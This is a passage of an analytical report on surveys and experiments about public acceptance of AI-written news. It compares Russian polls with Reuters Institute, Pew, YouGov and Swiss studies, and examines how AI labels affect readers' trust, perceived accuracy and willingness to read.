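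The contrast was sharper in general attitudes to AI. VTsIOM's *ИИ, который тревожит (американцев) и воодушевляет (россиян)* (2026), whose title means "AI, which worries (Americans) and excites (Russians)", reports that the spread of AI excited 21% of Russian internet users and 10% of American ones. About 41% of the Russians and 25% of the Americans rated its benefits to society highly, while 52% of the Russians and 57% of the Americans thought the risks were high.

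TASS's *Russians more optimistic about artificial intelligence than Americans, poll shows* reports that 25% of Russians surveyed were worried about AI in daily life, slightly fewer were excited, and 47% felt both anxiety and excitement. Russians were more enthusiastic than Americans, half of whom were worried, but their most common answer was mixed, so the title makes them sound more optimistic than they were. Someone with mixed feelings about AI could easily use it at work and still dislike the idea of a newspaper without journalists.

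Polls on related subjects found similar reluctance, although their methods are unclear. In September, Vedomosti reported that 77% of Russians preferred advertising without AI content. In November, CNews covered a poll by the streaming service KION Music and the media project Hi-Tech Mail in which more than half of respondents opposed using AI in art.

### Trusting AI answers and refusing AI news

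A week after the coverage of Rambler&Co's October poll, CNews' *Россияне доверились искусственному интеллекту* ("Russians have put their trust in artificial intelligence", 2026) reported that 68% of Russians trusted the answers AI gives in search results, up from 43% a year earlier. This seemed to contradict the poll. The figures came from Faves Communications, a communications agency, which surveyed 1,509 Russian internet users online in October 2026. CNews does not explain how the agency found the respondents.

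Faves has a commercial interest in the result. Its founder, Yulia Tsareva, concluded that businesses should try to appear in reputable media, because AI systems and readers both give weight to the original source. Communications agencies ordinarily help clients do that. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but one of them changed faster than opinions usually do. The share of respondents who distrusted AI answers because they believed all of them were paid for fell about sevenfold in a year, to 3%, which implies around a fifth in 2025. A different mix of respondents or different answer options could have caused some of that fall, and some of the rise in trust.

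The 68% is the sum of three answers, each of which combined trust with a reason for it:

| Answer on AI search results | Share |
|---|---|
| Rely on them when they link to authoritative sources | 35% |
| Rely on them because AI analyses a large body of data | 22% |
| Rely on them because neural networks are unbiased and cannot lie | 11% |
| Trust them only in part, because AI makes too many mistakes | 19% |
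| Distrust them, to avoid coming under AI's influence | 10% |
| Distrust them, because all the answers are paid for | 3% |

People who want links accounted for 17 of the 25 points of growth, as their share rose from 18% to 35%. The other two groups together grew from 25% to 33%.

The Faves and Rambler&Co results could both be true even if very few people held both views. If both figures applied to the same population, the 68% who trust AI search and the 37% who refuse AI-written news outlets would add up to 105%, so the overlap could be as small as 5%. It could also be as large as 37%, if everyone who refuses those outlets trusts AI search. No published survey put both questions to the same people.

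Those who do hold both views may have good reasons. The largest group in the Faves survey trusts AI answers because they link to a source with a reputation, and for most news that source is a publication with reporters. If AI wrote every publication, AI answers would have fewer such sources to link to. For these readers, refusing a fully AI-written outlet follows from their reason for trusting AI answers. The argument is weaker if the outlet links to court records, official statistics and company filings, because readers could then check its articles as they would a search answer.

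A refusal by someone from the other two groups is harder to explain. A person who relies on AI because it can process so much data should see the same advantage in an AI newspaper. Someone who thinks neural networks cannot lie has no reason to fear invented facts, so they would have to object for other reasons, such as concern for journalists' jobs or the pleasure of reading human writing.

People also use search answers and news differently. Somebody who asks an assistant about train times has chosen the question, can ask another, and will soon find out if the answer was wrong. A news outlet decides what its readers hear about, and they may never learn of a mistake or an omission. A joint poll by Sber and Rambler&Co in October 2025 drew 130,000 volunteers on the company's sites, and TASS reported that 75% treated AI recommendations as advice that could sometimes be wrong. That low level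 of trust is enough for choosing a restaurant, but perhaps not for following a war.

Russians had already drawn a similar distinction in 2024, when the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a Moscow university, and the research company ROMIR surveyed 2,500 fairly experienced technology users aged 18 to 65. Their report, *Информационные технологии в восприятии россиян* ("Information technologies as perceived by Russians", 2024), found that 61.8% thought AI was better than people at searching for information and 53.9% thought it was better at analysis, but 58.1% thought it was worse at creative work. People might accept AI-written news if they think of it as information but not if they think of it as writing, which may be why a digest and a newspaper column get such different reactions.

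Greater use of AI has not clearly weakened these limits. In the second round of the same research, described in ROMIR's *Practice vs. Panic*, the share of AI users rose from 27.3% to 39.2%, but more people were also convinced, from their own experience, that AI is worse than humans at creative work and at producing new ideas. In VTsIOM's telephone results, the share who want AI confined to some areas was the same in 2026 as in 2023. These surveys give publishers little reason to expect readers' objections to fade as they get used to chatbots.

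Weekly AI use may also be lower than Anna Ivanova's figure of more than 70% of the population. In VTsIOM's *Нейросети в нашей жизни* ("Neural networks in our lives", 2026), from July, 78% of internet users had used a neural network in the past year, and 58% of that group did so every week, which is about 45% of all internet users. Even if the 58% referred to all internet users, it would be well below her figure.

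### The low standing of news in general

People who refuse to read an AI news outlet may also distrust outlets written by humans. On 1 December, Kommersant's *Доверие к новостям упало до исторического минимума* ("Trust in news has fallen to a historic low", 2026) reported a talk by Vasily Chyorny, director of strategic communications at the analytics company Brand Analytics. He said that, for the first time, more people in Russia trust no source at all than rely on television, and that audiences listen more to acquaintances and favourite channels than to links to articles on media sites. This seems to conflict with the Faves finding that links to authoritative sources are what make AI answers credible, unless people count their favourite channels as authorities.

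Chyorny also gave figures that are easy to mistake for Russian ones. He cited research by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center, that found 37% of nearly 100,000 people in 48 countries trusted the news. The figure matches Rambler&Co's headline result by coincidence. He also said that trust in large media had fallen by 11 points in five years and that only 20% of users would accept an AI answer without checking the facts, but Kommersant does not make clear which country either figure describes.

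Low trust in existing media could affect the October results in both directions. Someone who believes that journalists serve their owners may hope a machine would be more neutral, which could explain some of the 11% who said their trust would grow. Others may have said they would not read an AI outlet because they hardly read any outlet. Rambler&Co could have measured this by asking half the participants about an unfamiliar outlet with human writers. If 20% had said they would not read that outlet either, only about 17 of the 37 points would be due to AI.

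Distrust of news may also come from AI. In the 2024 survey by HSE and ROMIR, 49.7% of respondents thought it likely that technology would make it impossible to trust any information, including photographs, videos and phone calls. People with that fear might stick to outlets where they know the writers, or give up on news entirely. Their choice would depend on whether they could tell AI content from human work. In a Faves survey that CNews reported in June, 70% of internet users were sure they could recognise AI content.

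### The surveys side by side

| Question | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to AI-written texts in an outlet | Rambler&Co, October 2026: over 2,000 visitors to its sites | 37% would not read it if AI wrote all the texts; 11% would trust it more |
| Human authors or AI's style | Rambler&Co, August 2026: over 2,500 visitors to its sites | 55% prefer human texts; 45% interested in AI's style |
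| Acceptable uses of AI in content | The same visitors | 44% administrative work only; 14% short news and digests |
| Whether AI will replace media workers | SHUM, August 2026: 111 young journalists | 82% say it can only supplement them; 9% expect replacement soon |
| Opinion of news articles made with AI | VTsIOM, May 2026: 1,600 adults from a probability panel | 45% would think worse of them |
| Where AI should be used | VTsIOM, July 2026: 1,600 adults by telephone | 67% some areas; 19% everywhere; 9% nowhere |
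| Whether AI products need labels | The same adults | 77% yes, up from 69% in 2023 |
| Trust in AI search answers | Faves, October 2026: 1,509 internet users online | 68%, up from 43% in 2025; 35% trust answers that link to authoritative sources |

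## What surveys in other countries found

Rambler&Co did not ask its visitors about an outlet with human writers, so there is no baseline for its 37%. The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford has asked people about news by AI and news by journalists side by side since 2024. Its surveys on the subject do not cover Russia, but the paired questions help separate objections to AI from a low opinion of news in general.

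### The comfort gap

*Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) describes an online survey that YouGov ran in June and July 2025. It covered about 2,000 adults in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. YouGov set quotas for age, gender, region and political leaning, then weighted the answers by the same characteristics.

People usually join online panels by choice, so this was an opt-in poll too. Simon and colleagues therefore give no margin of error and do not treat differences of two points or less as meaningful. They warn that such panels include too many well-educated and politically active people and miss people who are offline. But they do publish the wording of their questions.

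Respondents rated how comfortable they were with using news produced in four ways:

| Who makes the news | Very or somewhat comfortable, 2025 | Change since 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely AI | 12% | −2 |
| Mostly AI, with some human oversight | 21% | 0 |
| Mostly a journalist, with some help from AI | 43% | +2 |
| Entirely a journalist | 62% | +4 |

The "comfort gap" is the difference between comfort with AI-led news and comfort with human-led news. It is 50 points between news made entirely by AI and news made entirely by people. The professional opt-in samples that Pew tested in 2021 were off by about six points on average, and an error several times that size would still leave a wide gap. The gap appears in all six countries but is larger in the UK and Denmark and smaller in Japan and Argentina. Younger people are more comfortable with AI-led news than older people are, but they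 also prefer news by people.

About 38% of respondents did not say they were comfortable even with news made entirely by a journalist. Presumably some had no strong feelings and others dislike the news whoever writes it. Low comfort with news in general therefore explains only part of the low comfort with AI news, since about five times as many people were comfortable with a journalist's work as with AI's.

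Some human oversight of AI-made news raised comfort by only 9 points, while putting a journalist in charge, with AI as the helper, raised it by another 22. The first gain may have been small because people doubt that the checking happens. Only 33% thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. The share was 57% among people who strongly trust the news and 19% among those who strongly distrust it. A promise of human checks would therefore mostly reassure readers who already trust the news.

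These results also suggest that many of the 56% in the Rambler&Co poll who supported further development of AI in the media under human control may have pictured a journalist who uses AI, rather than an editor who approves articles written by AI.

### No softening by 2026

The gap between comfort with news made by journalists and comfort with news made entirely by AI widened by 6 points between 2024 and 2025, mainly because comfort with journalists' own work rose. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway to the original six countries. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, the same share as before. The share who had used generative AI to get information in the past week rose from 24% to 38%.

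The comparison is imperfect because the three new countries could hide a small change in the other six. Still, if using chatbots quickly made people comfortable with AI-made news, some increase should have been visible.

Chatbots differ from newspapers, however, and few people have knowingly encountered AI in the news itself. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that an average of 20% had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week, and 24% had seen an AI label. Most respondents were probably judging AI-made news they had only imagined, as Rambler&Co's participants were.

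### Cheaper and faster, but less trustworthy

Simon and colleagues also asked how news made mostly by AI, with some human oversight, would compare with news made entirely by a journalist. For each quality, they subtracted the share who expected less of it from the share who expected more. People thought AI would make news cheaper to produce (+39) and more up to date (+22), but less transparent (−8) and less trustworthy (−19). They wrote that people think, to some extent, that AI will benefit publishers more than users.

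The score for accuracy was only −2, so on average people expected AI news to be much less trustworthy but not much less accurate. They may want someone to be accountable for a story. Oleg Mavrin of VTsIOM gave a similar explanation for Russian caution. Or they may suspect that a publisher who cuts spending on writers will also cut spending on reporting. The accuracy score could also be near zero because two large groups held opposite views.

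Pew Research Center's *Americans largely foresee AI having negative effects on news, journalists*, published in April 2025, found that 66% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. The question did not mention journalists, though, and people who worry about AI's mistakes may think reporters make just as many.

People in the six countries expected AI to make the news more up to date (+22), yet only 4% in the Rambler&Co poll named faster news as the main benefit of AI. If Rambler&Co's participants also expected AI to speed up the news, few may have named this as the main benefit because they already found the news fast enough.

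### Spelling, headlines and sport

When Simon and colleagues asked about separate newsroom tasks, they specified that AI would do most of the work with some human oversight. The table compares the results with the closest answers from Rambler&Co's October poll.

| Task | Comfortable, six countries, 2025 | Nearest answer in the Rambler&Co poll |
|---|---|---|
| Editing spelling and grammar | 55% | 63% named error-free text as the main benefit |
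| Making charts and infographics | 47% | 27% would entrust instructions and explainer cards to AI |
| Writing a headline | 41% | 21% would entrust headlines to AI |
| Writing the text of an article | 33% | 20% would entrust sports news, 10% breaking news |

Spelling came first in both surveys, though one asked what people would accept and the other what they thought AI was good for. People also seem to regard AI proofreading as minor. When YouGov asked Britons in February 2026 which uses of AI journalists should disclose, proofreading was the only use for which fewer than half wanted disclosure (49%). For articles published without a human editor, 91% wanted it.

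AI-written headlines were about twice as widely accepted in the six countries as on Rambler&Co's sites. This does not necessarily mean Russians object to them more, because the Reuters Institute's respondents rated every task separately, while Rambler&Co's may have had to pick a single format. The rankings are therefore safer to compare than the percentages. In both surveys, explanatory material ranked above headlines, and headlines above full articles.

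Switzerland may be an exception. Daniel Vogler, who led the Swiss study that Scheidegger describes, said people there accept AI most readily for research, data analysis and translation, and are critical of using it to write headlines or entire texts.

The results for sport and breaking news are harder to compare with those from other countries. The task figures from 2025 do not distinguish between subjects, but the Institute's 2024 survey found more comfort with AI in "soft" news, such as arts and lifestyle, than in politics and international affairs. This is consistent with the Rambler&Co poll, in which respondents chose sports news twice as often as breaking Russian and international news. But breaking news is also more urgent than a match report, so the poll cannot show whether the subject or the urgency put people off.

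Wording made a large difference to the Institute's own figures. A third of respondents were comfortable with AI writing the text of an article under some human oversight, but in the same questionnaire only 21% of the same people were comfortable with news made mostly by AI under some human oversight. Perhaps they assumed in the first case that a journalist had still found the story and made the phone calls. This 12-point difference is larger than many of the differences between countries that make headlines.

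### Whether people would read it

The Swiss study comes closest to Rambler&Co's question. In 2024, 23.8% of its respondents said they would read articles created entirely by AI, and 53.6% would read articles by journalists who had used AI. A year earlier, Udris, Ryffel and colleagues (2023) found that 29.1% would read fully AI-generated content and 84.3% would read news made without AI. That 55-point gap is close to the 50-point gap in the six countries, although the Swiss researchers asked about reading and the Reuters Institute asked about comfort.

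Rambler&Co published the share of people who would not read such texts, while the Swiss researchers published the share who would, 23.8%. The other 76% of the Swiss may include people who were undecided as well as those who would refuse, so it is not directly comparable with the Russian figure, which is half as large. Both results would be correct for a population in which 24% would read an AI-written outlet, 37% would not and 39% did not know.

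Willingness to pay was even lower, with 6.2% of the Swiss saying they would generally pay for news generated entirely by AI and 25.2% for news produced with its help. At most about a quarter of those willing to read fully AI-generated news would therefore pay for it. A fully AI-written outlet that depends on subscriptions would face a harder test than the one in Rambler&Co's question.

The most negative result comes from Britain, where YouGov found that 72% of respondents would be less likely to read an article if a language model had written part of it, and 3% would be more likely. The 72% is nearly double Rambler&Co's 37%, even though YouGov asked about a much smaller use of AI. However, "less likely" covers everything from slight reluctance to firm refusal, so people who would still read most such articles could have chosen it.

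Nearly half of Americans do not want news from generative AI, according to research by the journalism institute Poynter and the University of Minnesota. Poynter (2025) also reports that 20% think publishers should not use AI at all. At least a quarter of Americans therefore reject news from AI but do not object to every use of it by publishers. VTsIOM's telephone survey suggested a similar pattern in Russia, where few people oppose AI everywhere.

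Pew Research Center asked about quality instead. In its August 2024 survey of a probability sample of 5,410 American adults, 41% said AI would write a news story worse than journalists do, 19% said better, and 20% said about the same. Respondents were more pessimistic about AI's effect on news. Half expected it to harm the news people get over the next 20 years, and 10% expected it to help. Even among those who thought AI would be good for the country overall, only 34% thought it would be good for news. These answers are over two years old, and AI has become a much better writer since then.

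Republicans trust national news organisations much less than Democrats do, yet in Pew's survey 21% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats said AI would do better than journalists. If distrust of the press made people prefer AI news, that difference should be larger. Distrust could still explain some of the 11% in the Rambler&Co poll, because Russian distrust of the media may have other causes.

Education made more of a difference. About 56% of American graduates expected AI to have a negative effect on news, compared with 44% of people who had not gone beyond high school. Online panels tend to include too many educated people, and the Reuters Institute's quotas did not cover education, so its figures for how comfortable people are with AI news may be slightly too low.

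### Trust in AI and trust in the news

The Institute's largest survey, the *Digital News Report 2026*, covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. It is the source of the 37% trust figure that Vasily Chyorny cited, which is unrelated to Rambler&Co's 37%. The trust figure is an average across markets, so it does not show how much Russians trust their media. Russia would be only a small part of that average if it was included at all, and it was not among the 48 markets in the 2025 edition.

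The Decoder, a news site about AI, citing the 2026 edition, reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%, and that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news. That this is higher than the 37% does not show that people trust AI more than journalists, because the 44% is a share of people who chose to get news from a chatbot, while the 37% is a share of a group that includes people who avoid the news altogether.

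No Russian survey asked the same people about AI search answers and AI-written news. The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey came close. About 54% of respondents had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, and half of them trusted such answers, which is at least 27% of the whole sample. Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. So at least 15% trusted AI search answers but were not comfortable with news made by AI alone. Many of those who trusted the answers said they checked them against other sources when the topic was health or politics, which becomes difficult if AI writes those sources too.

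### Why the results do not rank countries

Surveys of Americans alone have produced quite different measures of opposition:

| What Americans were asked | Unfavourable answer |
|---|---|
| Comfort with news produced mostly by AI (Reuters Institute, 2024) | 52% uncomfortable |
| AI's ability to write a news story (Pew, August 2024) | 41% say worse than journalists |
| Whether they want news from generative AI (Poynter, 2025) | Nearly half do not |
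| Opinion of a news article after learning that AI was used (Pew, June 2025) | 56% would think worse of it |

The first figure, 63% for the UK, comes from the *Digital News Report 2024*, as reported by the trade publication IBC. Opinion may have shifted a little between surveys, but the results probably differ mostly because the surveys asked different questions.

People can be uncomfortable with something they use every day. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 77% of respondents used news daily and 51% thought news media use generative AI always or often, so at least 28% were in both groups.

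People who already believe nothing in the papers have little trust to lose when AI takes over the writing, and may truthfully answer that it makes no difference. A country where few people trust journalists could therefore look tolerant of AI. Whether people refuse to read an outlet also depends on their alternatives. Someone with five good news sites gives up one more easily than someone whose town has a single local paper.

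Mixing these measures can reverse the order of two countries. In VTsIOM's May survey, 45% of Russian internet users said they would think worse of a news article made with AI, compared with 56% of Americans in Pew's survey. But comparing that 45% with the 41% of Americans who said AI writes worse than journalists would make Russians look more hostile. Rambler&Co's 37% is lower than all four American figures, but it counts only people who chose the most drastic answer to a question about the most extreme use of AI.

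Comparisons between countries are more reliable within a single survey. Simon and colleagues used one to show that the comfort gap is smaller in Japan and Argentina than in the UK. Even then, translators have to find a word for "comfortable" in each language, and people in some countries may be more likely to choose the ends of a scale.

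## What experiments with AI labels show

Surveys mostly record how people react to AI-made news they have only imagined, whereas people in experiments read it. In the simplest design, a researcher adds an AI label to an article for a randomly chosen half of its readers. Both groups read the same text, so if their ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the label caused the difference.

Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups fair even if every reader is a volunteer. Random sampling, which Rambler&Co's poll lacked, is a way of choosing who takes part. Without it, the result describes those volunteers, and other people might react to the label more strongly or not at all.

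Researchers have mostly measured four outcomes, and a label can change one without changing the others. Perceived accuracy is how true readers think the text is. Perceived quality is how clear, interesting or fair they find it. Trust in the outlet is about the publisher, not the article. Willingness to read is closest to what Rambler&Co asked, but it can mean wanting to finish the current article or wanting more AI-written news, and a reader may want the first without the second.

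### Three early experiments

Much of the recent research builds on three experiments from 2023 and 2024. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) asked 1,976 Americans to rate the accuracy of 16 headlines in the style of Facebook posts. Half were true and half were false. ChatGPT had written eight of the 16, and people had written the rest. An AI label lowered the accuracy rating of the AI-written headlines by 0.21 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Labelling human-written headlines as AI-generated lowered their ratings by about as much. A "false" label lowered ratings about three times as much as the AI label, so readers did not take "AI-generated" to mean "untrue".

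In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon focused mainly on trust in the outlet. They gave each of 1,483 Americans one of three articles produced by an AI start-up's system, on the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries and the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. The byline named an invented outlet, Intelligent Press. Readers who saw an AI label rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.9 among those who saw no label. The label hardly changed ratings of the article's accuracy and fairness.

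The loss came mainly from people who already trusted the news and knew how journalists work. The label made no difference to the most distrustful readers, although Toff and Simon had expected people who distrust the news to prefer a machine. That counts a little against the idea that the 11% in the Rambler&Co poll who said their trust would grow are people disappointed by human journalists.

The experiment most similar to the poll took place in German-speaking Switzerland in May 2024, with 599 participants recruited through a survey company. Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News*, an earlier version of which was titled *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality*. Each participant read two excerpts of up to 150 words about Swiss politics. One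 group read articles from the public broadcaster's website, another read ChatGPT's rewrites of such articles, and a third read articles ChatGPT wrote from only a headline and an opening summary.

Before learning who had written the excerpts, participants rated the three kinds within 0.2 points of each other on a five-point scale for expertise, readability and credibility. These ratings do not show that the excerpts were equally accurate, because ChatGPT was given only the headline and summary and had to supply any further details itself, which readers had no way to check.

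The researchers then told everyone how the texts had been made and asked about two kinds of willingness:

- **Continuing the article.** Readers of AI-assisted texts scored 0.57 points higher than readers of journalists' texts, and readers of fully AI-written texts scored 0.70 points higher (0.53 and 0.61 standard deviations).
- **Reading AI-generated news in future.** Neither AI group differed clearly from the readers of journalists' texts.

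Gilardi and colleagues think the greater wish to read on, which seems to contradict the poll, may only be curiosity. People who have just rated a text may want another look once they hear that a machine wrote it. The question about future reading is closer to Rambler&Co's. Reading a decent AI-written text did not clearly make people more willing to read others, though the sample was too small to rule out a gain of up to 0.4 points.

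### How large the effect is

Those three experiments used opt-in samples. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a probability sample of 3,861 British adults. Participants read an article about universal basic income on a page that resembled BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and a notice that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It did not change support for the policy or concern about misinformation online.

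The scales differ, so the table gives each change as a percentage of the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers.

| Experiment | What readers rated | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, US, 2023 | Accuracy of headlines | −4% |
| Altay and Gilardi, US and UK, 2024 | Accuracy of headlines | −2% |
| Toff and Simon, US | Trust in the outlet | −4% |
| Wang and colleagues, UK, 2024 | Accuracy of an article | −4% |
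| Wang and colleagues, UK, 2024 | Interest in the policy | −3% |
| Gilardi and colleagues, Switzerland, 2024 | Willingness to continue an AI-written article | +17% |
| Gilardi and colleagues, Switzerland, 2024 | Willingness to read AI news in future | No clear change |

These losses look very small compared with the 37% of poll respondents who would refuse to read an outlet written entirely by AI. If the label in Toff and Simon's experiment had made some readers lose all their trust and had not affected the rest, those readers would have been only about 7% of the group. However, one article labelled as AI-written gives readers much less to object to than an outlet that publishes nothing else.

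People may also misjudge their own reactions. After Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, 62% of participants thought AI labels would make headlines seem less true to them, but the measured effect was small. Both findings can be right if labels make headlines seem slightly less true to many people. In that case, a yes-or-no question makes the reaction look bigger than it is.

Pooled effects are also small. Wang and Huang, in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, combined 30 experiments and found that naming a machine as the writer slightly lowered credibility. A 2026 meta-analysis of 31 studies by Kim, Lee and Park found a small penalty for both the article and its source. The two analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

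A broader review, *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026), examined 47 studies and found no consistent penalty to credibility or trust. Of the 28 studies that gave a clear direction for credibility, nine had mixed results, eight found no effect, six found a gain and five found a loss. Of the 15 that did so for trust, six found no effect, five had mixed results, four found a loss and none found a gain.

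Counting results this way can hide a small effect, because small studies often miss it. The median study in the review had about 336 participants. A study of that size, split into two equal groups, would detect a loss of trust as large as Toff and Simon's less than half the time. There could therefore be a small average penalty even though most of the studies found none. The review gives more reason to doubt that the penalty is the same everywhere than to doubt that it exists.

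The effect of an AI label may depend partly on how familiar readers are with AI. Wang and colleagues first gave half of their participants a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. They expected this to make the label more damaging, but it made the label less damaging. Their figures imply that the label lowered scores by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and 0.08 among those who had. In mid-2024 only 58% of the British public had heard of ChatGPT, so the label may have unsettled some readers simply because it was unfamiliar.

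If so, the loss of perceived accuracy has probably shrunk since then, although the Reuters Institute's surveys found no matching rise in comfort with AI-made news.

### Full authorship, partial authorship and editors

Readers who see only the label "AI-generated" have to guess what the AI did. In their second experiment, with about 3,000 Americans and Britons, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what the label meant. They told one group that a journalist had written the article and AI had polished it. They told another that a journalist had chosen the topic and provided sources, and AI had written a first draft. They told a third that AI had chosen the topic and written everything.

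The label had no clear effect in the two groups where a journalist took part. It lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by an average of 0.08 points when AI had done everything, and by 0.10 when participants got no explanation. Because the last two results were similar, Altay and Gilardi concluded that readers assume full automation unless told otherwise.

Participants' answers to direct questions are weaker evidence for that assumption. On a seven-point scale of agreement, those who weren't given a definition gave 5.1 to the statement that "AI-generated" means AI wrote the whole article, but they also gave an average of 4.8 to lesser uses, such as summarising an article or drafting it. PsyPost's *Readers struggle to understand AI’s role in news writing, study suggests* describes a different study, in which readers saw bylines saying that an article was written with or by AI.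 Most of them imagined that a human writer had also been involved, and made up accounts of how the work had been divided. Readers may be more likely to imagine a human working with AI when they see a byline than when they see only a label.

A better explanation could therefore help an ordinary newspaper that uses AI for some tasks. It would do less for a fully AI-written outlet, because AI does write everything there. Such an outlet could have journalists who choose the topics and find the sources, which would fall somewhere between AI writing a first draft and AI doing everything. The experiment had a group for each of those two cases but did not test the combination.

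One of the experiments that Licenji and Hoxha reviewed included an invented outlet with only AI content, the closest match to the poll's imaginary outlet. AI authorship was associated with more mistrust and less willingness to engage. Because the experiment varied several features of the news items at once, it cannot show how much of this was due to the AI notice itself.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared articles with no notice of AI use, a one-line notice and a detailed one. The detailed notice listed the steps that used AI, confirmed that human editors had overseen the work and gave a contact for reporting errors. Despite mentioning this oversight, it led to lower trust and fewer subscriptions, while the one-line notice made little difference.

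This finding is a problem for publishers who plan to reassure readers with a longer explanation, but the evidence is thin. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) discusses what appears to be the same experiment and reports that it had 34 readers. The detailed notice also combined reassuring information about the editor with a reminder of everything AI had done, so nobody can tell which part put readers off. A sample this small also can't prove that one-line notices are harmless.

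The readers still wanted outlets to be open about using AI. Prajod reports that short notices led some of them to search the text for signs of AI, and that readers suggested instead details that appear on request, a graphic showing AI's share of the work, a notice for the whole outlet, or a "no AI" label on human work. A notice for the whole outlet would suit one written entirely by AI, since the same disclosure would apply to every article.

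### Politics, sport and false claims

Rambler&Co's visitors were more willing to trust AI with sports news than with breaking news. Experiments give some support for this difference. In Wang and Huang's analysis, readers did not rate news lower overall when a machine was named as the writer, but they did for social and political topics. Kim and colleagues found a similar tendency for topics that involve people's values, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Toff and Simon found little difference in the label's effect between articles about *Barbie* and Hunter Biden, though they had too few readers per article to be sure.

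Licenji and Hoxha add that on politically charged subjects, readers' reactions to AI often depend on what they already believe. A supporter and an opponent of a politician may therefore react differently to the same label, and a national average would not show this difference.

However, labels do not necessarily make political writing less persuasive. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policies. The arguments moved their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named AI or a human expert. Wang and colleagues similarly found that labels did not change support for basic income. Readers seem able to rate a text lower because of its author and still be persuaded by it.

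An AI label even makes some readers trust a text more. The Debrief describes an experiment with 433 participants in which an AI label made true posts seem less credible and often made false ones seem more credible. One explanation is that people assume a machine's claims are factual. Some of the 11% may assume the same about an AI-written outlet, which would make their greater trust sincere but risky.

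### The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment

Most experiments only collect ratings, but one tracked what readers did afterwards. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026), Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper that employs one of the four researchers. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, 94% of them subscribers, took one of two randomly assigned picture quizzes. In one they had to spot AI-made images, and in the other they had to identify the countries where photos were taken. People got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz and 88% in the other.

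The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations and lowered trust in news sources, including the newspaper itself. The fall in trust was 0.05 standard deviations according to slides from July 2026, and 0.1 according to the abstract of *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. But daily visits to the newspaper's site rose by 2.5% over the next three days. After five months, the share who still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher than among people who took the other quiz, or about a third fewer cancellations.

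These readers were reacting to learning that fakes elsewhere are hard to recognise, not to AI in their own newspaper. A newspaper that checks its pictures becomes more useful when other sources get worse. Rambler&Co asked about an outlet written entirely by AI. The German result does not show that readers would accept such an outlet, but it may suggest that those who refuse would turn to newspapers that check their pictures.

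It also shows that trust can fall while reading rises, but the participants were exceptionally loyal readers. Those who took the other quiz rated their trust in the newspaper at 2.9 out of 3, and visits rose mainly among people who already read it heavily.

In a British experiment reported in *AI images, labels and news demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues showed 2,870 adults the same article with either an agency photograph or a similar AI image, with or without a credit or label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter barely changed on average. Many participants could not remember where the picture came from, and many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Participants who believed they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even if the picture was a real photograph.

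That 10-point gap is less certain than the other results because the researchers randomly assigned the picture, not the belief. People who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its photographs. Still, a label is unlikely to change behaviour if readers do not notice or remember it.

### Worse text, or nobody responsible

Readers might refuse AI-written news because they expect it to be worse, or because no person answers for it. Licenji and Hoxha similarly distinguish judgements about the quality of information from judgements about whether AI is a legitimate producer of journalism.

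Some of the evidence favours the first explanation. Readers find the same text less accurate when it has an AI label, and 40% of Toff and Simon's participants said AI writes news worse than people do, while 11% said better. Tests of the texts themselves give little support to that view, though it could put people off even if it is wrong. The Swiss readers rated human and AI texts equally when they did not know the author. In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, which covered 27 European countries, AI-written headlines scored slightly higher for credibility than human ones (2.40 against 2.34).

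But low expectations may not be the only reason people are reluctant to read AI news. The Swiss participants did not clearly become more willing to read it after learning that AI had written a text they had just rated as highly as others rated a journalist's. Two short excerpts may have been too little to change their minds, and fluent writing is not evidence that the facts are right.

The lack of a responsible person better explains why readers in Toff and Simon's study trusted the outlet less but did not find the article less accurate. It also fits the review, in which AI authorship sometimes raised an article's credibility but never clearly raised trust. Altay and Gilardi's definitions fit both explanations, because a journalist who takes part in the work can answer for the article and catch mistakes.

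The detailed notices are the main evidence against this second explanation. They mentioned human oversight and gave readers a way to report errors, but trust still fell. Readers may not have believed the notices, since most respondents to the Reuters Institute's survey doubted that such checks are routine.

Toff and Simon found that most of the label's damage to trust disappeared when the article ended with links to the original reports on which it was based. Links let readers check the article and show them that reporters did the underlying work, though they don't make anyone at the AI outlet responsible for it. Links were also the most common reason respondents gave in the Faves survey for relying on AI search answers.

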